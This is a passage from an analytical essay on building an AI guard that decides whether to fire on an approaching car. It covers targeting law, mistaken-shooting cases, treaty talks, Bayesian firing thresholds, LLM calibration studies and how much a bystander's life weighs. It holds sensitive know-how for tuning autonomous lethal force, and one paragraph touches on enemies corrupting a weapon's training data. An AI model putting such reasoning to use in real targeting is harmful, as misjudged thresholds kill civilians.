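Article 57 also forbids attacks that are likely to cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military advantage. This proportionality rule does little for a misidentified bystander because it covers civilians whom the attacker expects to hit incidentally. An attacker who believes the two people in the car are bombers does not count them as civilians, so only the duties to verify and to resolve doubt protect them.

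States and lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. Some doubt always remains in war, so if any doubt were enough, armies could hardly attack anyone. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. France made a similar declaration about the safety of its own forces. In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, in the circumstances, that the person is a combatant.

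The 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contains any presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military targets. This change moved the American position much closer to its allies', but the revision does not state how strong the information must be.

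Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, two scholars of the law of targeting, think the permissible doubt varies with the stakes, so an attacker may accept more uncertainty about a more valuable target. On that view, the law already includes something like an expected-harm calculation, and a bomb that could kill forty people would justify firing on weaker evidence than one that could kill four. If the presumption is instead a fixed minimum, too little evidence about the car rules out firing, however many lives are at risk in the convoy. A designer can respect both views by setting a minimum standard of evidence and calculating expected harm only when the evidence meets it.

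None of these tests sets a percentage for how likely an attack must be, but they all lead to the same result in the easiest case. If the guard knows only that one in 100 such approaches is an attack, it cannot reasonably believe that this car is attacking, so it may not fire.

The duty to verify may require more of a machine than of a soldier. Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, taking into account the danger to the attacker's own side. A soldier might have to step into the open to get a better look at the driver. An unmanned escort vehicle can drive forward and look, provided this doesn't leave the four people behind it exposed. If the only downside of a check is a half-second delay or a dented bumper, it will be hard to argue that the check was not feasible.

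### Honest mistakes and reasonable ones

The law judges a mistaken attack by what the attacker knew at the time. A leading case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of homes across northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of that charge in 1948. The judges thought he might have been wrong but could honestly have concluded from the facts in front of him that military necessity required the destruction.

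The International Criminal Court's definition of the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. A soldier who truly believes that a family car is a bomb does not intend to attack civilians and will usually escape conviction, even if the belief was careless. Ordinary criminal law is stricter in some countries. In most American states, people who kill in self-defence must have reasonably believed that they were in danger. English law requires only that the belief was honest. A jury may treat an unreasonable belief as a sign that the defendant is lying about it, but if the jurors accept that the belief was genuine, it can support the defence even though it was unreasonable. The force must still be reasonable for the danger the defendant believed in.

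A police killing in London tested the English rule. On 22 July 2005, officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician, on an Underground train at Stockwell station. Suicide bombers had killed 52 people in the city two weeks earlier, and others had tried and failed the day before. Police were watching a block of flats they had linked to one of the failed bombers, and de Menezes lived there. The officer who was supposed to film people leaving was relieving himself when de Menezes came out. Surveillance officers followed de Menezes onto a bus without establishing who he was. By the time he reached the station, the firearms team believed they were chasing a suicide bomber, and two officers shot him several times in the head at close range.

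Prosecutors charged neither officer, because they did not think they could prove that the officers' belief was not genuine. A jury did convict the Metropolitan Police, as an organisation, of endangering the public under health and safety law, and the judge fined it £175,000. The 2008 inquest jury did not accept that one of the officers had shouted "armed police", or that de Menezes had moved towards that officer before the shooting.

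A cousin, Patricia Armani Da Silva, argued at the European Court of Human Rights that the English test was too lenient to protect the right to life. In *Armani Da Silva v United Kingdom* (2016), the court rejected the complaint by 13 votes to four, concluding that English law was not significantly different from its own test. The court's test also depends on whether the person honestly and genuinely believed that force was necessary. The judges consider whether there were good reasons for the belief from that person's point of view, and without them would find it hard to accept that the belief was genuine.

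The two standards still give different results for someone who panics. A frightened guard who sincerely takes a reversing delivery van for a bomb has a defence in England and probably none in a state that requires a reasonable belief. Even in England, the guard could lose a civil suit, because the House of Lords ruled in 2008 that a mistaken belief is a defence in civil cases only if it was reasonable.

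Neither standard transfers easily to an AI agent, and the honest-belief standard hardly transfers at all. Its purpose is to spare people who did their best under pressure. An agent trained so badly that it puts the probability of attack at 97 percent for every white van would still meet that standard every time, because 97 percent is what it actually concluded. The test has to be whether the conclusion was reasonable, and that depends largely on what the agent's makers and commanders did beforehand.

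Courts have already examined the planning behind a shooting as well as the conduct of the person who fired. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar killed three members of the IRA, an Irish paramilitary group, after their superiors had told them that the three could set off a car bomb at the press of a button. The three were unarmed, and there was no bomb in the car. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, what they had been told. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain's planning of the operation had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. De Menezes also died largely because of a failure before the final seconds, when police went from suspecting a building to being certain that a man who had left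 it was their suspect. With an AI guard, almost everything a court could examine happens before the guard sees the car.

### When a state's machine makes the mistake

If an army's autonomous system mistakenly attacks another country's forces or citizens, the victim's government will ask whether the state that deployed it broke international law. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter does not settle whether that exception covers a state that wrongly but sincerely believes it is under attack.

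Suppose two foreign warships are passing lawfully through a country's waters, and the country's unmanned submarines mistake them for attackers and sink them. Under strict liability, the country has broken the law, however carefully it built and tested the submarines, because there was no attack. States have not adopted this standard. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane, the United States suggested that a state might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and several other governments seemed to agree. The United States later compensated the victims' families without admitting liability.

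States would most probably accept a standard of good faith and objective reasonableness. Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, has tentatively defended a version of it for defensive reactions made on the spot, under which the mistake must be honest and one that a reasonable state in the same position could have made. In the case of the submarines, the country would have to show that, before deploying them, it used enough good training data, tested them in realistic conditions and reviewed whether they could comply with the law of armed conflict. It should also withdraw them after the first error and test them again, and it may owe compensation even if it did nothing unlawful.

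A stricter standard would require an "abundance of caution". Before deployment, the state would also have to demand very high confidence in the system's performance, pay friendly hackers to try to break into it, and test it against a hostile system built by an ally or by another part of its own forces. The submarines would probably fail this standard, since such testing should have exposed the fault. Some lawyers might think reasonableness already requires these checks for a weapon this new.

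The difference matters because very few states have experience with such systems. If being reasonable means doing what other states do, and those states test little, then testing little is reasonable. Naming the checks avoids that problem. The checks are also a far smaller burden than the harm they might prevent, and none of them is specific to submarines, so the maker of the convoy's guard could adopt them without waiting for any government to agree.

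Sabotage complicates the question of fault. If an enemy corrupts the training data before the state tests its submarines, the state is probably still responsible for what they do, provided that reasonable security would have kept the enemy out and reasonable tests would have revealed the damage. If the enemy breaks in after careful testing, the state could argue that events were beyond its control. That argument gets weaker each year, because everyone now knows that attackers try to corrupt AI systems. (Two states' machines can also provoke each other without any sabotage, and the states could hardly call that unforeseeable either.)

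### Whether an unmanned system may defend itself

A robot has no life to protect, so it is doubtful that self-defence justifies force when someone attacks only the robot. No treaty answers the question directly. In an armed conflict it often makes little difference, because enemy soldiers who shoot at a drone are lawful targets anyway. It matters in peacetime, in tense periods between states, and whenever the apparent attacker may be a civilian. For tense periods, Leys proposed that swarms take the first hit.

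American rules are the most permissive. Their definitions of hostile act and hostile intent cover property that commanders have designated for protection, which could include an expensive drone. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, also exempts some weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels from special high-level review, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people.

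By contrast, Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows state agents to kill in defence of a person when this is absolutely necessary, but does not list damage to property as a ground for killing. A police robot in Paris could not lawfully kill a vandal to save itself. The convoy's guard should follow the same principle wherever it operates. It may fire to protect the four people, but it should never kill anyone solely to save the escort vehicle.

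### American policy, the Red Cross and the Geneva conference

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. An AI guard that decides on its own to fire at an occupied car would probably need that review, because it would be hard to fit within any of the exemptions.

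The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants much tighter limits. With the United Nations, it has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The second ban would rule out the convoy's guard if it chose to shoot at the driver, however accurate it was. An ICRC expert objects to reducing human life to data and sensor readings at all, and better sensors would not resolve that objection.

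In June 2026, the ICRC (2026) asked states to launch negotiations on such rules at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva that November. The UN and the ICRC repeated the call in August and warned that the risks had intensified (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

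The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate them, according to JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. States instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

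Delegates spent most of a night on the choice of verb. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold favours a treaty and regards the result as a failure. The ICRC (2026) also expressed regret. In a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called the outcome a significant step forward.

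Both descriptions are defensible. After more than ten years of discussion, states have finally agreed to draft something, but they have not agreed on what it should contain or whether it will be binding. This process is unlikely to produce a new rule that binds the convoy's guard before 2029, and Russia or the United States could still prevent one after that.

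## Calculate how sure the agent must be before it acts

The law prohibits firing on too little evidence but does not set a percentage for how sure the agent must be. A designer can calculate one by comparing the expected harm from firing with the expected harm from holding back. If the law requires more certainty than the calculated percentage, the legal minimum still applies.

### The action threshold

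Let p be the probability that the car is attacking, given everything the agent has seen. Assume that force always works, so firing at a real attacker saves all four people in the convoy. The death of one protected person counts as one unit of harm, and killing one innocent person counts as k units, where k is the harm weight. The attackers' deaths count as zero, which is a moral judgment.

If the agent fires, it does harm only when the car is harmless. The probability of that is 1 − p, and two innocent people die, so the expected harm is 2k(1 − p). If the agent holds back, people die only when the car is attacking, and then four die, so the expected harm is 4p. Firing does less expected harm when 4p is greater than 2k(1 − p). Solving for p gives the action threshold:

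p* = 2k / (2k + 4)

If killing a stranger counts as no worse than failing to save someone in the convoy (k = 1), the threshold is 2/6, or one in three. At k = 5, it is 10/14, or about 71 percent. For any k, the agent should fire when the odds of an attack are better than k to 2.

Doctors use the same formula when they have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer derived it by finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In the convoy, B is 4 and H is 2k. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it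 is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

The threshold also depends on how many people are in the car and how reliably force stops an attacker. If the car carries four people instead of two, the threshold rises to one half at k = 1 and to 83 percent at k = 5. It rises to the same levels if the car carries two people but force stops an attacker only half the time. An agent that can count the people in a car, or that knows its gun is unreliable at long range, should recalculate the threshold for each car.

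At k = 1, the formula permits force against a car that is twice as likely to be harmless as to be attacking, because four deaths are worse than two. But it would be hard to persuade a court that the agent reasonably believed the car was attacking. In such a case, the legal minimum prevents the agent from using force.

### From a base rate to a probability

The agent starts from the base rate of one attack in 100 approaches and revises its estimate each time it sees a sign. At the base rate, 100 of every 10,000 approaching cars are attacking and 9,900 are harmless.

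Suppose an alarm responds to a car's speed and path, and sounds for 95 percent of attackers and 5 percent of harmless cars. With 100 attackers and 9,900 harmless cars, it would sound for 95 attackers and 495 harmless cars, so only about 16 percent of the cars that set it off would be attacking. Someone who took the 95 percent as the chance that such a car is attacking would overestimate the danger about sixfold.

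The agent then flashes a warning light, which 90 percent of attackers and 20 percent of harmless drivers ignore. Finally, it checks whether the car changes lanes when the convoy does, as 60 percent of attackers and 12 percent of harmless drivers do.

| What the agent has seen | Attackers remaining | Harmless cars remaining | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
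| The alarm | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| The alarm and an ignored warning | 85.5 | 99 | 46% |
| The alarm, an ignored warning and a matching lane change | 51.3 | 11.9 | 81% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results without the counting. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often it appears with attackers as with harmless people. The ratios are 19 for the alarm (95/5), 4.5 for the ignored warning (90/20) and 5 for the lane change (60/12). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by all three gives odds of 427.5 to 99, or about an 81 percent chance that the person is an attacker.

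The absence of a suspicious sign is also evidence. If a driver sets off the alarm but then slows down at the warning, as 80 percent of harmless drivers but only 10 percent of attackers do, the probability of an attack falls from 16 percent to about 2 percent. An agent that counts suspicious signs but not reassuring ones will become too suspicious, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

### What four rules do over 10,000 approaches

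The table compares four rules on the same 10,000 cars. Weighted harm is the number of protected people killed plus k times the number of innocent people killed.

| Rule | Innocent people killed | Protected people killed | Weighted harm at k = 1 | Weighted harm at k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Fire on the alarm alone | 990 | 20 | 1,010 | 4,970 |
| Fire on the alarm and an ignored warning | 198 | 58 | 256 | 1,048 |
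| Fire on all three signs | 24 | 195 | 219 | 314 |

Firing on the alarm alone is the worst rule at either weight. It saves 380 people in the convoy but kills 990 who threatened nobody, so an agent with only this alarm should never fire.

Two signs make firing worthwhile at k = 1 but not at k = 5. At k = 1, the 46 percent probability is above the threshold of one in three. Three signs are enough at both weights, and remain enough until k reaches about 8.6. Above that, the agent should not fire, whatever these sensors detect.

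It may seem odd that waiting for the third sign is better even at k = 1, when two signs already clear the threshold. The reason is that many cars never show the third sign. Among those that set off the alarm and ignore the warning but do not change lane, the probability of an attack is only 28 percent, which is below one in three. An agent that can check for the lane change should do so and spare those cars. (The table assumes that checking takes no time, which on a real road could cost the convoy its last chance to fire.)

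### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group of drivers. Among harmless drivers, those who set off the alarm must be no more likely than the rest to ignore the warning. That is implausible because the alarm responds to speed, and someone rushing a pregnant woman to hospital is both driving fast and unlikely to notice a flashing light.

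Suppose 60 percent of the harmless drivers who set off the alarm also ignore the warning, and half of those also change lane with the convoy. After two signs, 297 harmless cars remain instead of 99, and the probability of an attack is 22 percent. After three, about 149 remain instead of 12, and the probability is 26 percent. The agent should then not fire, even at k = 1. If it multiplied the probabilities as if the signs were independent, it would put the probability at 81 percent, fire, and kill 297 innocent people to save 205.

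Testing each sign separately would not expose this error. It could still be true that 20 percent of all harmless drivers ignore the warning and 12 percent change lanes. The designer has to measure how often the signs appear together, especially among harmless drivers.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) explains a standard formula for weighing agreement when errors are correlated. If n reports have normally distributed errors with a correlation of ρ, they provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the effect in ten AI models that acted as judges. Even when all ten agreed, their verdict provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, and using different model families or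 prompts did not remove the shared errors. A designer who has several models vote on whether to fire should expect their agreement to overstate the evidence to a similar degree.

Some models handle correlation between reports well when told how strong it is. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated how closely reports from the same source were correlated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as they should have. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three identical copies as about 2.9 separate reports.

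Telling a model to count each source only once made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent. So a blanket instruction to discount repeated evidence can't replace measuring how correlated the reports are, and a guard on a real road won't be given that correlation in its prompt.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 80 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage it gives. The agent must be calibrated because it compares its own percentage with a fixed threshold. If it reports 81 percent for each car in a group where only 60 percent are attacking, at k = 5 it will fire at cars it should spare, even though its threshold is correct.

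Soldiers' judgments in Afghanistan may have been much further off. The convoy and checkpoint shootings that Oppel reported killed 30 people and wounded 80, none of whom proved to be a danger. A fuller quotation in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal* adds that none of the vehicles in which troops had hurt someone contained a bomb or weapons, and that many had families in them. If, for illustration, those people were hurt in 100 separate shootings and none involved an attacker, the true probability of an attack when troops fired would probably be below about 3 percent. With the convoy's numbers, firing at 3 percent would make sense only if a stranger's life counted for about a sixteenth of a soldier's. More likely, the soldiers greatly overestimated the danger. The true probability could be higher if the military recorded shootings of actual bombers in a different category.

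Testers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into groups, find the gap in each group between the forecast and what happened, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a forecaster can score perfectly and still be useless. If 1 percent of cars attack, an agent that gives every car a 1 percent chance of attacking is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which cars are more likely to attack.

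Expected calibration error can also be low even when the agent makes the errors that kill people. Only about 63 of the 10,000 cars show all three signs. If an agent were 21 percentage points too confident about those cars and perfectly calibrated on the rest, its expected calibration error would be about 0.1 percentage points. Testers should therefore check the cases near and above the threshold separately, and they will need many approaches, or realistic simulations, to find enough such cases.

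An agent calibrated on one road will also be wrong on another with a different base rate. The likelihood ratios are more likely to carry over, although drivers in a new district may respond differently to a flashing light. Storing the ratios and combining them with a local base rate is safer than learning a single percentage for each kind of car.

If the agent is a language model, testers need to check its stated confidence before treating it as a probability. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that models are often well calibrated after their initial training but that later training can damage their calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate, though still useful for ranking cases. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026)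 found that agents became overconfident when they gathered evidence with noisy tools such as web search. Testers can correct for a steady bias by replacing each stated figure with how often the agent was right when it gave that figure. For example, if the agent was right 60 percent of the time when it said "90 percent", they would treat "90 percent" as 60 percent.

Language models are also weak at revising the probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs during a conversation. Shao's near-perfect results do not contradict this, because those prompts spelled out every reliability and correlation.

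Even a well-calibrated model may not act on its probabilities. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 leading models questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a share price would rise over the next ten trading days. The models could make a prediction, search for more information or decline. Given only the question, they made a prediction 6.5 percent of the time. When they also had a professional-looking panel of market indicators, they did so 54 percent of the time, though the probabilities they gave barely changed. Invented figures had about the same effect as real ones. The models differed widely, and four of the 12 never made a prediction, whatever the panel showed. An AI guard with many sensor readouts is in a similar position, so its designer should check that adding readouts doesn't make it more likely to fire at the same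 probability.

The wording of the threshold can also matter. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models the same decision with the threshold stated as a probability, as how much worse one error is than the other, and as the odds of a bet. If a missed attack is r times as bad as a mistaken one, the threshold is 1/(r + 1), which for the convoy gives p* again. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to following the instructed threshold, and weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet. In every test, a missed attack was at least twice as bad as a mistaken one. The convoy falls within that range at k = 1 but not at k = 5, where the mistaken attack is the worse error.

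In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used older models' medical decisions to infer how heavily the models weighed each kind of error. The models' own descriptions of how they weighed errors did not match what their decisions implied. Telling a model how to weigh errors usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. Stating the probability in the prompt made decisions much more consistent, though it also changed how the models appeared to weigh errors.

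Given these results, a designer should not leave the whole calculation to a language model. The model can help recognise the signs, and ordinary code can then combine the likelihood ratios, correct for correlation and compare the result with the threshold. An investigator can then check each step.

### When nobody knows the base rate

Suppose the records show only that between 0.1 and 5 percent of approaches are attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes one way to reason with such a range: imagine a committee whose members each accept a different base rate. Every member sees the same evidence and applies Bayes' rule. After the alarm and an ignored warning, the member who started at 0.1 percent puts the probability of an attack at about 8 percent, and the member who started at 5 percent puts it at about 82 percent. Both thresholds, 33 and 71 percent,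 fall between these figures, so at either weight the members disagree about whether the agent should act.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a rule for such cases. It starts from Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with two urns, one holding 50 black balls and 50 red and the other an unknown mix. People are indifferent between the colours but prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this, because if black seemed less likely than one half, red would have to seem more likely than one half.

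Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider several probabilities and judge each bet by the one that makes it look worst. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions behaves as if following this rule. One condition is that hedging between two equally good options never makes things worse. The proof does not determine how wide a range of probabilities a guard's designer should use.

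Under the rule, the agent chooses the action whose worst expected harm is smallest. Firing does the most expected harm on a quiet road, where the car is probably harmless, and holding back does the most on a dangerous road.

Minimax regret compares options differently. The regret of an action is how much more expected harm it does than the best available action would have done. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) defines it over a whole set of probabilities as the most one could expect to gain by switching to another option. The rule picks the action whose greatest regret is smallest. After two signs, the figures per car are:

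| | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst expected harm from firing | 1.84 | 9.21 |
| Worst expected harm from holding back | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Greatest regret from firing | 1.53 | 8.90 |
| Greatest regret from holding back | 2.91 | 1.45 |

Under both rules, the agent fires at k = 1 and holds back at k = 5. Preparing for the worst therefore favours restraint only when holding back has the less terrible worst case, and that depends mostly on k. The worst-case rule switches from firing to holding back at a k of about 1.8, and minimax regret switches at about 1.6. With two options, minimax regret amounts to using the midpoint of the probability range, here 45 percent.

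### Objections to the worst-case rules

Only the two ends of the range affect the result, so whoever sets them can decide the outcome. If an analyst lowers the top of the range from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the worst-case rule switches from firing to holding back at k = 1, even if everyone still thinks 0.4 percent is the most likely figure. Defenders of the rule can answer that a single base rate is just as easy to manipulate and also hides the uncertainty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), two of the best-known critics of these rules, grant part of this in *Rejoinder*, where they accept that the standard Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

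Averaging over the range of base rates gives a result that depends on how the analyst weights them. If every rate from 0.1 to 5 percent is equally likely, the probability after two signs is 69 percent. If the analyst spreads the likelihood evenly over orders of magnitude instead, it is 52 percent. Neither weighting is obviously right, though here both lead to the same decisions after two signs as the worst-case rules.

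If the agent is completely ignorant and the base rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, no evidence narrows the range, because committee members who start out certain never change position. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. Under both rules, the agent then only compares four deaths with 2k, and at k = 1 it would fire at every car, even one whose driver had stopped and waved. One reply is that nobody is ever that ignorant, since someone who has watched a road for a week can rule out a base rate of 100 percent. A designer should still make sure that missing data cannot reset the agent's range to 0 to 100 percent.

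Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that people who follow such rules may be influenced by costs they can no longer recover and may refuse free information. The convoy example shows how information can become worthless. Before the convoy sets out, a designer using the worst-case rule at k = 5 would choose firing on all three signs over never firing, because never firing could lead to as much as 2,000 units of harm per 10,000 approaches, if the base rate is 5 percent, while firing on all three signs could lead to at most about 1,090. But once a car has shown all three signs, the range runs from 30 to 96 percent, and the same rule requires holding fire. An agent that applied the rule afresh to each car would never fire, whatever its sensors detected.

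The same reversal occurs under minimax regret because the worst-case base rate changes. Before the journey, both plans do the most harm on a dangerous road, but after three signs, firing looks worst on a quiet road.

The practical reply is to choose the plan in advance and have the agent carry it out without reconsidering. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) works out the conditions under which such rules stay consistent over time. This approach suits a fleet because its designer is choosing a policy anyway. But the agent will follow the plan even if the road turns out to be quiet. With one attack in 1,000 approaches, the three-sign plan kills 24 innocent people to save about 21 in the convoy, which at k = 5 is far worse than never firing.

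Sometimes new evidence makes the range wider. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You know nothing about the statement and cannot see which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 50 percent. If the coin lands with the statement face up, it has landed heads only if the statement is true, so the probability of heads could now be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The standard reply is that each committee member has updated sensibly and that they disagree about what the toss means. A sensor of unknown reliability can widen the range of a guard's estimate in the same way, which is a good reason to test the sensor before connecting it.

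Minimax regret has its own fault, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* notes is well known. Adding an option that the agent would never choose can change its choice between the others. At k = 1.7, an agent following the rule holds back after two signs. Suppose it is then given a missile that would also destroy a second bomb further up the road. Firing the missile would save two more people if the attack is real but kill six innocent people if it isn't. The agent never chooses the missile, because it could do so much harm. But the missile would do better than either alternative on a dangerous road, which raises the regret of holding back so much that the agent now fires its gun. One can argue in the rule's defense that regret ought to depend on what else was possible. But a change of equipment can then change whom an armed agent shoots, so engineers would have to retest the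 rule every time they fitted a new weapon.

A designer who wants the agent to show restraint when it is uncertain has to build that in. The agent could fire only if even the lowest probability in the range is above the threshold. This fits the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. After three signs the lowest probability is 30 percent, so the agent would hold back even at k = 1. On a road where 5 percent of approaches are attacks, this rule would lead to about 1,030 more deaths in the convoy per 10,000 approaches and spare 23 innocent people.

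Narrowing the range of possible base rates is often better than arguing about which rule to use, and the designer does not need an exact rate. If the signs are independent and more than about one approach in 172 is an attack, firing on three signs at k = 5 does less expected harm than holding back. The threshold is the same for firing on two signs at k = 1. A run of about 515 approaches without an attack would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below that threshold, if the danger had stayed the same throughout. If an insurgent group moved into the district last week, most of those approaches are weak evidence of today's rate.

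## Decide how much a stranger's life weighs against the principal's

After an alarm and an ignored warning, the convoy's guard should fire if the harm weight k is 1 and hold back if it is 5. The designer cannot determine the right value from sensor data, because it depends on why killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one, and on whether a number can express the difference.

### Why the weight should be above 1

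The usual explanation is that people's right not to be killed is stronger than their claim to be rescued. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes two ways to justify killing someone in defence. One is a liability justification, which applies when the person has no right against the force, usually because they are attacking someone who has done nothing to deserve it. The defender does not wrong them and owes them no compensation, which is why attackers' deaths can count as zero when lives are weighed.

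A lesser-evil justification is a justification for killing someone who still has the right not to be killed. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think the engineer may divert it. But because the workman still has that right, the good has to be much greater than the harm.

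This gives a rough way to estimate k. One of the encyclopedia's examples assumes that a rescuer may kill one bystander as a side effect of saving five people but not of saving four, which puts k between 4 and 5. The guard aims at the people in the car, and many philosophers think killing someone intentionally is harder to justify than killing them as a side effect, so the guard's k should be higher. But with the three signs described earlier, a guard with k above about 8.6 never fires. A designer who accepts these judgments and still wants a usable weapon must therefore choose a k between roughly 5 and 8.6.

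If k were 1, the guard could knowingly push one harmless driver into the path of a bomb to save two people in the convoy. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will object that k should be 1 because every death is equally bad. They can answer the driver case by saying that a public rule permitting such killings would make everyone less safe, which is a good answer but also a reason to give the rule a higher k.

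The weight also matters when the car really is attacking. Suppose every attacking car carries one bomber and one hostage. Firing then kills an innocent person even when the guard is right, so at k = 1 the action threshold rises from one in three to two in five. At k = 4 or above, the guard should never fire, because the hostage's death counts for at least as much as the four deaths that firing would prevent. A designer might use a lower k for the hostage, whose death is a side effect, but should not assume that everyone in an attacking car is an attacker.

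### What makes someone liable

The philosopher Jeff McMahan devised a case called Mistake that closely resembles the guard's problem. A homeowner hears on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who is innocent and doesn't know about the escape, is driving nearby when his car breaks down, and he rings the doorbell to ask to use the phone. The homeowner takes him for the killer and aims a shotgun at him.

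Four main accounts explain when people become liable to defensive force. The twin is not liable under any of them, because he threatens nobody. They differ on whether the homeowner, who now threatens an innocent man, or a careful driver whose brakes fail is liable.

| Account | Who is liable | The homeowner | The driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Someone who is to blame for an unjust threat | No | No |
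| **Causal** | Someone who will violate another person's right unless stopped, even blamelessly | Yes | Yes |
| **Responsibility** | Someone who knowingly took a risk that became an unjust threat | Yes | Yes |
| **Moral status** | Someone whose action would be acceptable only if the victim lacked a right that the victim in fact has | Yes | No |

The choice of account can change the guard's decision in the driver's case. Suppose the guard is certain that a car with failed brakes, carrying only its driver, will kill all four people in the convoy. On the causal and responsibility accounts, the driver's death counts as zero and the guard may fire. On the other two, it counts as k, so at k = 5 the guard should hold back and let the four die. Many people find that too restrictive, and it is one of the main objections to the culpability account.

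Defenders of the responsibility account say that the homeowner took a gamble and gamblers should bear their own losses. In *Mortal Mistakes*, Christie (2022) replies that the analogy is poor because a gambler chooses to play, while someone who thinks a killer is at the door can avoid the gamble only by risking death. Christie also doubts that the homeowner is blameless, since a person who hears that a killer is nearby should keep the door locked, and attacking an unarmed stranger because of his face seems rash.

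Both of Christie's points count against the owner of an armed guard. The owner had months to decide whether to send the machine out and could have chosen another road or a better camera, so the owner was not forced to gamble, even if the homeowner was. The machine presumably has no rights to lose, so a family it is firing on may destroy it whichever account is correct.

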